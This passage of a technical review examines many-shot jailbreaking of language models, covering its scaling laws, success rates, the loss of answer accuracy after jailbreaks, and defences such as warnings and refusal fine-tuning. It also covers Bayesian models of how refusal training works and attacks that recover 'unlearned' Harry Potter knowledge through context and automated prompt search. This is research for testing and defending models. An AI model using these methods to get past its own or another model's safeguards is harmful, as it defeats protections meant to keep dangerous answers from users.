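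Success also typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length. A single power law can't produce that shape, although Kim and colleagues measured the share of harmful responses rather than negative log-likelihood.

Part of the disagreement may come from safety training. Before Llama 3.1 8B had its chat and safety training, harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers and harmless ones did not, as the 2024 study would predict. After training, harmful examples had less effect and harmless ones had more. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 against many-shot prompts, which may have taught the model to be wary of harmful examples in particular. Another reason, Kim and colleagues suggest, is that their examples came from public datasets that the models may already have seen, whereas the 2024 team generated new ones.

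Filler text could be useful to a tester because, like unrelated examples, it can't supply the answer, and it doesn't demonstrate a task either. Filler of the same length as the real examples also makes a good control. If both raise the score equally, the content of the examples isn't responsible.

### Compliance and correctness

A model that doesn't refuse may still answer wrongly, and none of the 2024 study's scores for malicious requests distinguish good answers from bad ones. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured both refusals and correctness. They made models refuse questions on subjects where the right answers are known, then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals and checked whether the answers were correct.

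In one experiment they gave Llama 3.1 70B a standing instruction to refuse biology and asked it 1,000 biology questions from WMDP. They recorded the share of questions it answered and its accuracy on those, which are $r$ and $a$ in the formula $s = r \times a$. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{a_0 - a}{a_0}$$

where $a_0$ is the accuracy of the model without the instruction, here 79.2%.

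With many-shot prompts of 50, 100 or 200 examples from the forbidden subject, the model answered fewer than 20% of the questions, but its accuracy on those was close to the original. If it answered 20% of the questions with 79.2% accuracy, its overall score would be about 16%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A tester who looked only at the overall score would conclude that the model knew no biology, even though it had kept nearly all of its knowledge of the subject.

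This experiment checks the method, because an instruction in the prompt doesn't change the weights and the model certainly had the knowledge. Many-shot prompting recovered correct answers to only a small share of the questions. The questions the model answered may also have been easier than the rest, so the accuracy figure could be somewhat inflated.

Some jailbreaks reduced accuracy far more. One that uses a second model to repeatedly rewrite the request cut accuracy on school mathematics by about 90%, although the target model had answered almost all of those questions correctly before. A low score after a successful jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Many-shot prompts were among the least harmful to accuracy, but they still produced errors. Given 100 examples, one model answered an arithmetic problem it had refused because of its criminal setting,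 but it gave 7 kilograms instead of the correct 20.

The number of responses counted as compliant also depends on the grader. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight automatic graders the same responses and the same four-category instructions. One small model put none of 900 responses in the compliant category, yet it agreed with the reference grader on 78% of them. On the main sets of responses, the choice of grader changed the reported compliance rate by a factor of 22 to 25. Anil and colleagues have stronger support for their counts because they checked their classifier against 2,000 human labels, but the classifier had no separate category for responses that neither refuse nor help.

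### More examples and more attempts

Reports on jailbreaks often give success rates that rise with the number of attempts. This is easy to confuse with the effect of many-shot prompting, which adds examples to the prompt and so changes the probability of a harmful response on each attempt. Making more attempts raises the chance that at least one succeeds without changing the probability for each attempt.

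If a prompt succeeds with probability $p$ each time, the probability of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A prompt that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 200 attempts with a probability of about 87%.

Repeated attempts can also produce a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain how in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using data that include 159 HarmBench requests. For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, which is much faster than a power law. But some requests have a tiny chance of success per attempt, and these keep failing long after the others have succeeded. If the distribution of per-attempt success chances has the right shape near zero, the average chance of failure across all requests declines as a power law. Llama 3 8B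 had no such group of very hard requests, and its average chance of failure fell faster than a power law.

The two laws also describe different quantities, so their similar shape on a graph is not evidence of a similar cause. Anil and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the probabilities, while Schaeffer and colleagues took the logarithm of the average success rate.

Published security figures need the same care. A VentureBeat comparison of three developers found that only one had published how attack success grew over 1 to 200 attempts. The article also cites Promptfoo tests in which the jailbreak success rate against GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could continue over several turns. Neither result measures the effect of 200 worked examples.

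On multiple-choice questions, marking a question correct if any of several attempts succeeds is useless as a measure of knowledge. Someone guessing at random among four options has a 90% chance of picking the right one at least once in eight tries. A tester should score one answer per question, or the average over attempts.

### Defences and newer models

Anil and colleagues found one defence that worked well without any training. They put a warning before the prompt and another after the final question, telling the model that someone might be trying to trick it. When the attack used 205 examples, the warnings cut its success rate from 61% to 2%. Putting 20 examples of refusals before the prompt only reduced it to 54%. They did not measure how often the warnings made the model refuse harmless requests.

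Later results suggest that the position of the warning mattered. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added one example of a refusal to many-shot prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. The attack succeeded on 63.5% of HarmBench requests without the refusal, 58.0% with it at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it after the final question. Scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed.

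Chen and colleagues also looked at the model's internal state while it read the same harmful question after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples. The state moved step by step from the region typical of harmful requests to the region typical of harmless ones. They argue that the examples act like a temporary round of harmful training. Their derivation is an approximation that holds only for small changes, so it supports an analogy with fine-tuning but does not prove equivalence. The shift in internal state fits the idea that examples weaken the trigger for refusal without changing the model's knowledge.

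The same study also covers more recent models. With 256 examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash responded harmfully to 10.7% of requests and DeepSeek-V3 to 12.1%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro also responded harmfully to about 10%, in tests that Chen and colleagues label as using 32 examples. That label is doubtful, because the same comparison lists Qwen 2.5 7B at 39.5%, and elsewhere they report that rate for 256 examples and 22.0% for 32. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful responses peaked at 64 examples.

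These rates are well below the 39% to 73% for Claude 2.0 at 205 examples, though the requests and graders differ. The fear that bigger models would be easier to jailbreak this way has not come true for these models, presumably because developers changed their training. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so the figures may not hold for newer models.

A model that resists many-shot prompts can still be vulnerable to other attacks. On another set of harmful requests, GPT-4o complied 10.1% of the time with many-shot prompts and 100% of the time in conversations that escalated gradually. Testing with many-shot prompts alone would have missed most of the harmful requests that the model could be made to answer.

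Training can do more against many-shot prompts than the 2024 results suggested. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations. Some were many-shot attacks that ended in a proper response. Others were ordinary conversations and pattern-completion tasks, included to preserve the model's other abilities.

They tested the model with up to 48 examples from three sets of harmful requests and one set of insults. With the longest prompts, the original model responded appropriately to between 54% and 79% of the harmful requests, depending on the set and the grader, and to only 3% or 4% of the insult prompts. After fine-tuning, it responded appropriately at least 96% of the time on all four sets. It did as well as before on a task it could learn only from examples in the prompt, and it refused fewer harmless requests. In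 long ordinary conversations, however, graders preferred the original model's replies.

The training also changed the slope of the logarithmic plot. On the insults, it went from −0.013 to roughly zero, so adding examples no longer helped. On one of the harmful sets, the curve still fell. The researchers projected that the fine-tuned model would start to comply on that set at around 256 examples, the number that worked on Claude 2.0.

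Ackerman and Panickssery credit their success to training on attacks that disguise who is speaking in the invented conversation, but the length of their test attacks relative to their training attacks may matter as much. Their training prompts contained up to 49 harmful examples, or 65 insults, and their tests stopped at 48, so they never tested the model on longer attacks than it had seen in training. In the 2024 study, training stopped at ten examples and testing went up to 30. The newer result shows that training can flatten the curve within the range it covers, but it is not known whether the curve stays flat at several hundred examples.

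A defence of this kind makes many-shot prompting less useful as a test of knowledge. If the developer has trained the model this way, or adds a warning to every prompt, hundreds of examples may produce no gain even though the knowledge is still in the weights. A tester would need to know about such defences before interpreting a failure, and ideally would run the same examples on a version of the model without them.

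## What refusal training changes in toy models and in Llama 3.1

Anil and colleagues found that refusal training made harmful answers less likely at the start but did not weaken the effect of further examples. Their power law describes this pattern without explaining it. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) started from an assumption about how a model uses its examples and derived a different curve. They used it to ask whether training removes a behaviour or only lowers the probability the model assigns to it before seeing any examples. If only that initial probability changes, enough examples should bring the behaviour back in full.

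### A model that updates on its examples

The assumption goes back to Xie and colleagues, who proposed in 2022 that a model learns many tasks in its original training and uses the examples in a prompt to infer which one to perform. By Bayes' rule, a task becomes more probable each time an example fits it better than the alternatives.

Suppose a prompt contains an invented conversation, and the model has two hypotheses about the assistant in it. Either the assistant answers every request or it is cautious. In all the examples, the assistant answers. The law needs these quantities:

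- $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the priors, the probabilities that the model gives to the unrestricted and the cautious assistant before it reads any examples.
- $P^+$ is the probability of an answer like those in the examples if the assistant is unrestricted, and $P^-$ is its probability if the assistant is cautious.
- $K$ is the efficiency, or how much each example counts. At $K = 1$ an example has its full weight, and at $K = 0.1$ it takes ten examples to do the work of one. It has nothing to do with the constant $K$ in the power law.

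After $n$ examples, the odds that the assistant is unrestricted are

$$\frac{w}{1-w} = \frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-}\left(\frac{P^+}{P^-}\right)^{Kn}$$

where $w$ is the posterior, the model's updated probability for the unrestricted assistant. The model's prediction is an average of the two hypotheses, weighted by the posterior:

$$p(n) = w\,P^+ + (1-w)\,P^- = \frac{\rho^+ (P^+)^{Kn+1} + \rho^- (P^-)^{Kn+1}}{\rho^+ (P^+)^{Kn} + \rho^- (P^-)^{Kn}}$$

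The expression on the right is the Bayesian scaling law.

If $P^+ = 0.6$, $P^- = 0.2$ and $K = 1$, each example triples the odds. The table shows what happens from two starting points.

| Examples | Posterior, prior odds 1 in 10,000 | Probability of a compliant answer | Posterior, prior odds 1 in 100 million | Probability of a compliant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 20% | 0.000001% | 20% |
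| 4 | 0.8% | 20% | 0.00008% | 20% |
| 8 | 40% | 36% | 0.007% | 20% |
| 9 | 66% | 47% | 0.02% | 20% |
| 12 | 98% | 59% | 0.5% | 20% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 60% | 30% | 32% |
| 17 | over 99.9% | 60% | 56% | 43% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 60% | 97% | 59% |

The first model passes even odds at the ninth example and the second at the seventeenth. In general, the number of examples needed to reach even odds is

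$$n = \frac{\log(\rho^-/\rho^+)}{K \log(P^+/P^-)}$$

The number of examples an attacker needs depends on the prior only through its logarithm, so training that made the unrestricted assistant another ten thousand times less credible would add only about eight. Lowering $P^+$ has a different effect because the prediction can never rise above the larger of $P^+$ and $P^-$. If training pushed $P^+$ down to 0.2, no number of examples would be enough.

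The derivation treats all examples as identical evidence, which real examples never are, and $K$ roughly corrects for this. With more than two tasks, the law requires a probability for each task paired with each other task's examples. Arora and colleagues limited the number of fitted values by assuming that each task assigns the same probability to examples from every other task.

### Suppressing four sources out of five

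Arora and colleagues first tried the law on models whose correct priors they knew. They trained small models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on equal amounts of text from five artificial sources. Each source was a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and produces a symbol at each step, here one of 50. The models had 1 to 16 layers and 8 million to 114 million weights, and training each took about the same amount of computation.

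Each test prompt joined short runs of symbols from a single source, and the score was the probability the model gave to the correct last symbol of each run. Models with one or two layers did not improve with more examples. For larger models, the fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal across the five sources, as they should have been. $K$ rose with the length of the runs, as expected, since a longer run gives more information about its source. The fitted values were therefore somewhat related to what they are supposed to measure.

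Supervised fine-tuning, here further training on text from the fifth source alone, then suppressed the other four sources. The amount of fine-tuning text ranged from 1% to 100% of the text in five passes through the original training data. Light fine-tuning changed the prior strongly but left the stored probabilities, $P^+$ for each source, mostly intact. Past a threshold, the prior moved abruptly to the fifth source. Heavier fine-tuning also lowered the stored probabilities for the other four.

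Larger models needed more fine-tuning before the prior moved, but the stored probabilities changed after about the same amount of fine-tuning in all the models. In a version of the experiment where every model trained for the same number of steps, large models also seemed to keep their stored probabilities for longer. Arora and colleagues attribute most of that difference to the small models not having finished learning the sources.

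A separate experiment instead used direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training that shows a model pairs of texts and trains it to favour one over the other. The preferred text came from one source and the rejected text from one of the other four. With between 0.1% and 10% as much data as the five passes, this training changed the stored probabilities for all the sources, and even the favoured source became less likely. This can happen because the method rewards only the relative difference between the two texts. If the preferred text falls from 50% to 25% and the rejected text from 10% to 1%, the method rewards the change because the preferred text has gone from five times as likely as the rejected text to 25 times as likely.

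The curves also became harder to fit. Arora and colleagues measured error as the typical gap between predicted and actual probability, divided by the average actual probability. The law's error was about 3–5% after the lightest supervised fine-tuning and about 11% after the heaviest, so the fitted values are least reliable for the models that training changed most.

Some of the recovery could also reflect patterns the models learned from the prompt rather than stored knowledge, because the examples came from the suppressed source itself. Testing a sixth source that the models had never seen would have shown how much they could learn this way.

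### Llama 3.1 8B Base and Instruct

Meta publishes Llama 3.1 8B in two versions. Base has only the original training, while Instruct was also trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Arora and colleagues gave both versions as many examples as fit in about 8,000 tokens, using 50 prompts for each of six sets of questions. One set tested common sense with true-or-false statements, one tested logical reasoning with four options, and three contained yes-or-no questions about unpleasant personality traits. The sixth contained harmful requests from HarmBench, with answers written by a model that had no safety training.

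The fitted prior for the unsafe behaviour was lower in Instruct than in Base on the harmful requests and the personality questions. With enough examples, the posterior still rose close to its maximum in both models. Arora and colleagues take this as further evidence that instruction training "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge".

The other fitted values don't support the word "merely". If only the prior had changed, $K$ and $P^+$ would be the same in both versions, but they are not:

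| Questions | $K$, Base | $K$, Instruct | $P^+$, Base | $P^+$, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Common sense | 0.399 | 0.222 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.033 | 1.539 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

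The personality rows have two values of $P^+$ because the researchers fitted the law separately to answers that show the trait and answers that show its opposite. On these questions, Instruct ended up following the examples more reliably than Base. On the harmful requests, $P^+$ fell by more than half, which lowered the most that examples could achieve, according to the law, from 85% to 39%. This looks like a change in the behaviour itself and not only in its prior probability.

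The law also fits worst on the harmful requests. Its error for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was 19% on that set and about 2% on the personality questions. For Google's Gemma 2B, the error on harmful requests was above 120%, which makes any fitted prior close to meaningless. The comparison does support the weaker claim that instruction training did not stop examples from bringing unsafe behaviour back.

"Task knowledge" is also a misleading name, because the experiment measured how readily the model complied, not whether its answers were correct. Every harmful answer began with the same short phrase of compliance, and the score was the probability of that phrase. The personality questions don't test facts either.

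### Other curves fit about as well

Arora and colleagues compared their law with the two power laws from the many-shot jailbreaking study and with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and not based on a theory of learning. The real models were seven instruction-trained versions of Gemma and Llama, with 1 billion to 405 billion weights.

| Law | Error on toy models, whole curve | Error on toy models, predicted from the first 5% | Error on real models |
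|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 2.7% | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Power law with a finite start | 2.7% | 11.4% | 16.4% |
| Logistic | 2.7% | 8.1% | 16.0% |
| Bayesian | 2.8% | 4.9% | 16.3% |

The Bayesian law was clearly better only at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%, which could help a tester who can use only a few examples. But when the researchers fitted the laws to the first half of each curve, the other laws did slightly better on all but the smallest model. On the real models, the logistic curve was better by a small but statistically significant margin.

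Arora and colleagues say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners, because non-Bayesian laws fit equally well. The same caution applies to the fitted priors, since each is a number that makes one formula match a curve that other formulas also match, and no one can observe a prior in a large model.

### Slow recovery and fast recognition

It is odd that a jailbreak needs so many examples if they work by helping the model recognise the task. Pan and colleagues found that even small models recognised ordinary tasks from eight examples, and that more examples did not improve their recognition. But Claude 2.0 still refused about half of the requests about deception after 128 examples.

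A difference in priors would in principle explain both the flat recognition and the slow recovery, as two parts of the same curve. Sorting film reviews is a common task in a model's original training, so it has a high prior, and a few examples bring the posterior close to 100%. Further examples can barely raise it. A model that has learned to refuse starts with a very low prior for the unrestricted assistant, so it needs more evidence to reach the same point.

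A low prior can't be the whole explanation, though. If each example tripled the odds that the assistant was unrestricted rather than cautious, a model that reached even odds only at the 128th example would have started at about 1 in $10^{61}$. Its behaviour would also change suddenly, since the posterior would go from 10% to 90% within four examples. Claude 2.0's rate of harmful answers rose much more gradually. Some of that may come from averaging over requests with different priors. But a whole paragraph of harmful advice should raise the odds by far more than a factor of three, which makes the slow recovery even harder to explain.

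Each example must therefore shift the odds less than its probabilities alone imply. With the invented probabilities above and $K = 0.035$, the value fitted to Instruct on harmful requests, a model with prior odds of 1 in 10,000 would need about 240 examples to reach even odds. Going from 10% to 90% would take about 114. These figures look much closer to the jailbreaking results. The calculation is only an illustration, because the real $P^-$ may be far below 0.2, in which case each example would shift the odds more. It also doesn't explain why $K$ is so small.

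Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, allow each further example to count for less than the one before. Their version of the law is

$$\log \frac{w}{1-w} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ is the logarithm of the prior odds, $N$ is the number of examples, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the evidence. If $\alpha$ is zero, the evidence grows in proportion to the number of examples, as in the table above. A larger $\alpha$ makes it grow more slowly.

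This makes the prior matter much more. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the first example triples the odds, a model with prior odds of 1 in 10,000 needs about 70 examples to reach even odds, and one with prior odds of 1 in 100 million needs about 280. Squaring the odds against a behaviour quadruples the number of examples needed, where the simpler law would only double it. Under these conditions, a low prior can explain slow recovery without being implausibly small.

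The remaining term, $a\,m$, is for activation steering, adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state to push it towards a behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues treat steering as a change to the prior, with $m$ as its strength and $a$ as its effect per unit of strength. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no personality questions and up to 128 examples. As predicted, steering towards a trait shifted the curve so that the model needed fewer examples, and steering away from it meant the model needed more. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. The law also predicted how many examples it would take to switch the model's behaviour, with a correlation of 0.97. Results were similar for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

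Another experiment came close to testing the explanation for fast recognition, using traits that the model already tends to express, such as an interest in science. The same law held for these traits, with a lower correlation of 0.87, and the curve sometimes rose more sharply or levelled off earlier. Llama 3.1 70B needed only a few examples even for the unpleasant traits, so the slow recovery seen in smaller models is not a fixed property of instruction-trained models.

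A curve that matches the Bayesian law can come from learning as well as from recognition, so the match does not show that the behaviour was already in the weights. Bigelow and colleagues gave the model financial sentences with the sentiment labels switched around, so that it had to learn a new mapping from the prompt. Learning the mapping took many more examples, but the law fitted almost as well as before, with a correlation of 0.96.

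### Whether models really update by Bayes' rule

Direct tests of whether in-context learning is Bayesian have had mixed results. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data carries no information. If the learner draws the next item from its own predictions and then updates on it, its predictions should not drift on average. Language models violated this requirement, and their uncertainty did not shrink with more data as it should have. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

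A related objection is that models often change their predictions when the same examples appear in a different order. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) traces much of this to how models encode position in the text. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues found that predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to those of a simple rule that uses observed frequencies as probabilities. Both scaling-law studies averaged their results, one over 50 prompts and the other over 100 random sequences, and Bigelow and colleagues note that their law fits averages better than individual results. Testers therefore have good reason to use several random orders rather than trust a curve from a single prompt.

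Researchers who tested models on coin flips disagree about where the errors lie. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models updated broadly as they should and went wrong mainly because they started from poor priors. If all biases are equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads on the next flip, after $t$ flips with $h$ heads, is $(h+1)/(t+2)$. *BayesBench* (2026) showed models one flip per turn, up to 100, and found that smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, while those of larger models frequently went too far towards 0 or 100%.

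With ordinary text, models seem to react too weakly to evidence. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) measured how far a piece of evidence, such as a remark about someone's reading habits, shifted a model's odds between two answers, such as two possible favourite novelists. They compared this with the shift implied by the model's own probabilities for the evidence. For Llama 3.1 8B Base, the actual shift in log odds was on average about 46% of the implied shift, and all the other models tested also fell short. Imran and colleagues don't know why, and they didn't test any instruction-trained models.

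Such under-reaction would push $K$ below 1, but a factor of about two is far too small to account for values like 0.035. A loss of sensitivity over long prompts may explain more. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models' updates became smaller and moved further from Bayes' rule as games went on, which fits with later examples counting for less.

### Changes inside the weights

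All of these studies use the model's outputs to infer what training changed. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined the weights instead. They collected harmful answers from jailbroken models and estimated how much setting each individual weight to zero would lower the probability of those answers. They then set the weights with the largest estimated effects to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

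Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-weight model, sharply reduced harmful answers under several kinds of jailbreak. General benchmark scores mostly held up, but the models followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests. Weights identified from one type of harm, such as malware, also mattered for others, such as hate speech.

In Llama 3.1 8B Base, the same procedure could not reduce harmful answers without a larger loss of other abilities. In snapshots of another model, OLMo 3 7B, the separation developed gradually during alignment training, especially after preference training. That is hard to reconcile with the view that training changes only a prior, and it resembles the toy experiments, where preference training altered the stored probabilities of every source. But aligned models have also had more training overall,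 and Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two effects. A model with a reorganised mechanism could also produce the same curve as one with a lower prior, since the Bayesian law describes only behaviour.

The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their dangers, and fine-tuning them on a few harmful answers largely restored their ability to produce more. Orgad and colleagues conclude that the procedure disrupted how the models produce harmful answers but left the underlying knowledge in place. When they tried the procedure on factual knowledge, they could not separate that knowledge from the model's other abilities in the same way.

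## The model made to forget Harry Potter, given context without the answers

It isn't very surprising when examples bring back answers after refusal training, because refusal training, unlike unlearning, doesn't aim to remove knowledge. In an early and much-studied attempt at unlearning, *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat forget the Harry Potter books. They reported success after about one hour on one graphics processor, compared with 184,000 such hours for the original training. They also published the model and invited others to look for any remaining knowledge of the books.

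### Training the model to continue the books generically

Eldan and Russinovich explain why the obvious method, penalising the model whenever it correctly predicts the next word of the books, works badly. If Harry introduces himself with "My name is", penalising "Harry" mostly damages the model's understanding of the phrase "my name is". They wanted the model to learn a plausible alternative for each word instead, ideally the one a model not trained on the books would have predicted. They estimated these alternatives in two ways.

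One was to train a copy of the model further on the books, so that it became even more inclined to continue any text with Harry Potter material. Words that the copy favoured more than the original did were probably specific to the books. If $v_{\text{base}}$ is the original model's list of scores for every possible next word and $v_{\text{reinforced}}$ is the copy's list, the generic scores are

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{base}} - \alpha \max(0,\ v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{base}})$$

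with $\alpha$ set to 5. The word with the highest generic score becomes the alternative.

The other method replaced the books' vocabulary. GPT-4 listed about 1,500 distinctive names and expressions with ordinary substitutes, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Tom" for Ron. The original model's predictions on the altered text then took the place of $v_{\text{base}}$ in the formula.

Finally, they fine-tuned the model with the real text of the books as input and the generic words as the target output. This trained the model to continue passages about Ron and Hermione as if they were generic characters. Afterwards it completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon". Its scores on ordinary benchmarks fell by less than three percentage points.

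### What the Familiarity score counts

To measure forgetting, Eldan and Russinovich used 300 prompts, mostly unfinished passages based on the books. GPT-4 graded each completion from 0 to 3. A 3 meant that it contained names or details unique to the books that were not in the prompt. A 2 meant typical themes, such as wizardry, that the prompt had not hinted at. Lucky guesses got a 1. With $n_3$ and $n_2$ as the numbers of completions with the top two grades and $N$ as the total,

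$$\text{Familiarity} = \frac{n_3 + 0.2\,n_2}{N}$$

This score fell from 0.290 to 0.007 during the training. Lynch and colleagues measured it again in 2024 and found a smaller drop, of 77% from the original model's score.

The grading is a weak point. Eldan and Russinovich found GPT-4 inaccurate enough that they checked the final completions by hand. To and Le (*Harry Potter is Still Here!*, 2025) later tried the same grading instructions with the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 questions, and only 28% of the completions that model flagged contained a reference to the books. Such errors matter most for an unlearned model, whose score is already close to zero.

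### A summary or the opening lines as context

Lynch and colleagues then tested what they called in-context relearning. They put either a short summary of the series or the opening lines of the first book before each test prompt, and scored the completion as usual. They tried to keep the answers out of the summaries. Across their tests, they could reliably extract more than a baseline amount of knowledge from the model.

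*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives exact scores for the same kind of test. The team included everyone from the earlier study, but they trained their own unlearned models with versions of Eldan and Russinovich's method.

| Model | No context | Summary | Opening lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.533 | 0.575 | 0.705 |
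| Unlearned | 0.044 | 0.071 | 0.037 |
| Unlearned through a small set of added weights | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| The same, with a penalty for predicting the books' real text | 0.058 | 0.130 | 0.095 |

The original model's scores show how much the context helps a model when its knowledge has not been suppressed. Some test prompts only hint at the books, so even a model with detailed knowledge of them may continue with a different story. The opening lines alone raised the original model's score by 0.172.

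The summary raised the first unlearned model's score by 0.027, or 61%, and the original model's by 0.042, or 8%. The unlearned model's relative gain is large mainly because its starting score was so low. That gain shows that the model still responds to the context. The absolute gain is a better guide to how much knowledge came back, and it was about 6% of the difference between the unlearned and original models' scores. On 300 prompts, a gain of 0.027 would mean about eight more completions with a detail unique to the books, or 40 more with generic wizardry.

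The model with the extra penalty responded more strongly to the summary, which raised its score by 0.072. This was more than the summary added to the original model's score, but still only 15% of the difference.

### Whether the context gave answers away

Even these modest gains may not come from recall. The test rewards naming characters, and the summary that Sheshadri and colleagues used can supply some of those answers because it names Ron Weasley, Hermione Granger, Dumbledore, Voldemort and Hogwarts. For example, one of Eldan and Russinovich's sample prompts begins "When Harry returned to class, he observed his best friends," and a model that had never seen the books could find those friends' names in the summary.

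GPT-4 had instructions to ignore anything already in the prompt. But if it was given only the unfinished passage, without the preceding summary, it would have counted names copied from the summary as familiarity. The summary could also have raised the score even if the model copied no names, since a model given a summary about wizards is more likely to write about magic, and generic magic earns a fifth of a point.

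The opening lines are a cleaner test because they introduce the Dursley family without mentioning Hogwarts or Harry's friends. With these lines as context, two of the three unlearned models scored slightly lower than without them, and the third scored 0.037 higher.

That failure is weak evidence of forgetting, however, because the models were trained to give generic continuations to text from the books, probably including these lines. Eldan and Russinovich describe the model as "pushed away" from Harry Potter words in contexts that would normally prime it to produce them. Text from the books may therefore trigger the suppression that a tester is trying to bypass.

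Comparing several kinds of context would help to separate these effects. For biology and cybersecurity, *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) compares passages of different lengths from texts the model was supposed to forget, texts it was supposed to keep, and Wikipedia. It also varies the number of worked examples. For Harry Potter, giving the summary to a model never trained on the books would show how much of the score can come from copying.

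### Trivia questions without priming

A test with no priming gave stronger evidence that the knowledge had survived. Lynch and colleagues used GPT-4 to help compile 1,239 trivia questions about the books, each with two possible answers. In one version the wrong answer was easy to rule out, and in the other it was a plausible alternative from the same fictional world. The unlearned model did about as well as the original.

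The model only had to answer "A" or "B". Lynch and colleagues suggest this is one reason the difference between the models shrank, since the unlearning had taught the model to avoid the books' vocabulary and answering with a letter doesn't require it. Familiarity does depend on that vocabulary. The training also lowered Familiarity on four of five related subjects, in a set that included *The Lord of the Rings* and *The Wizard of Oz*, which looks more like a broad change in word choice than the removal of facts about one series.

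Guessing could also make the two models look alike, because chance level is 50% and either model can rule out a silly option without knowing the books. The harder questions reduce this problem but don't remove it. Lynch and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to identify the correct answer from each model's internal state. The classifiers worked about equally well for both models on the easy questions, and the difference was fairly small on the hard ones. They could have learned some patterns in the question set, but the result is consistent with the knowledge still being there.

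Anyone who only chatted with the model would have reached the opposite conclusion. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) collects replies in which the model denied that J.K. Rowling wrote the series and credited Michael Morpurgo, another British children's author, even though the question had named Rowling.

The model revealed some knowledge even in free text. Eldan and Russinovich found that it could still supply the books' insult for people with non-magical parents, a word that was not in the prompt. They describe such leaks as no more than one could learn from Wikipedia. Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, got repeated mentions of Harry Potter in fewer than a dozen trials. In one, the model correctly explained that "muggle" comes from the series but said the series was "by Terry Pratchett".

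### Automated prompts

To and Le went further and searched for prompts that would make unlearned models reveal what they knew. Prompt-search methods repeatedly alter text added to a question and keep the changes that make a chosen reply more likely. To and Le applied one to 251 prompts and counted how often a model's reply contained at least one correct reference to the books that was not in the question. These are their results for Eldan and Russinovich's unlearning method:

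| Model | Original | Unlearned | Unlearned, after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 0% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32.7% | 0% | 8.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 69.7% | 15.5% | 53.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.6% | 22.7% | 67.3% |

A second unlearning method subtracts from the weights the change that extra training on the books would make. It leaked even more on the two models at the bottom of the table, reaching 80% and 85% after the search.

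These figures probably overstate what the models recalled. The search aimed for a reply that mentions Harry Potter by name, and the grading instructions count that name as a reference if the question didn't contain it, so a search could succeed by getting the model to repeat the target phrase. Each search also ran for up to 200 rounds and stopped as soon as a reply contained a reference, which gave each question many chances. To and Le did not run the search on the original models, so the rise above the original score for Llama 3.1 8B isn't a like-for-like comparison.

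They had a suitable control, ICLM-7B, which was trained without the books. But they used it only to judge how closely the unlearned models resembled one that had never been trained on the text, and did not report a search on it. The nearest substitute is OPT 2.7B, which produced no references in its original version. The search still got some from its unlearned version in 5.2% of cases. If a search can get that much from a model with almost no knowledge of the books, the 8.4% for Llama 2 7B is weak evidence of hidden knowledge.

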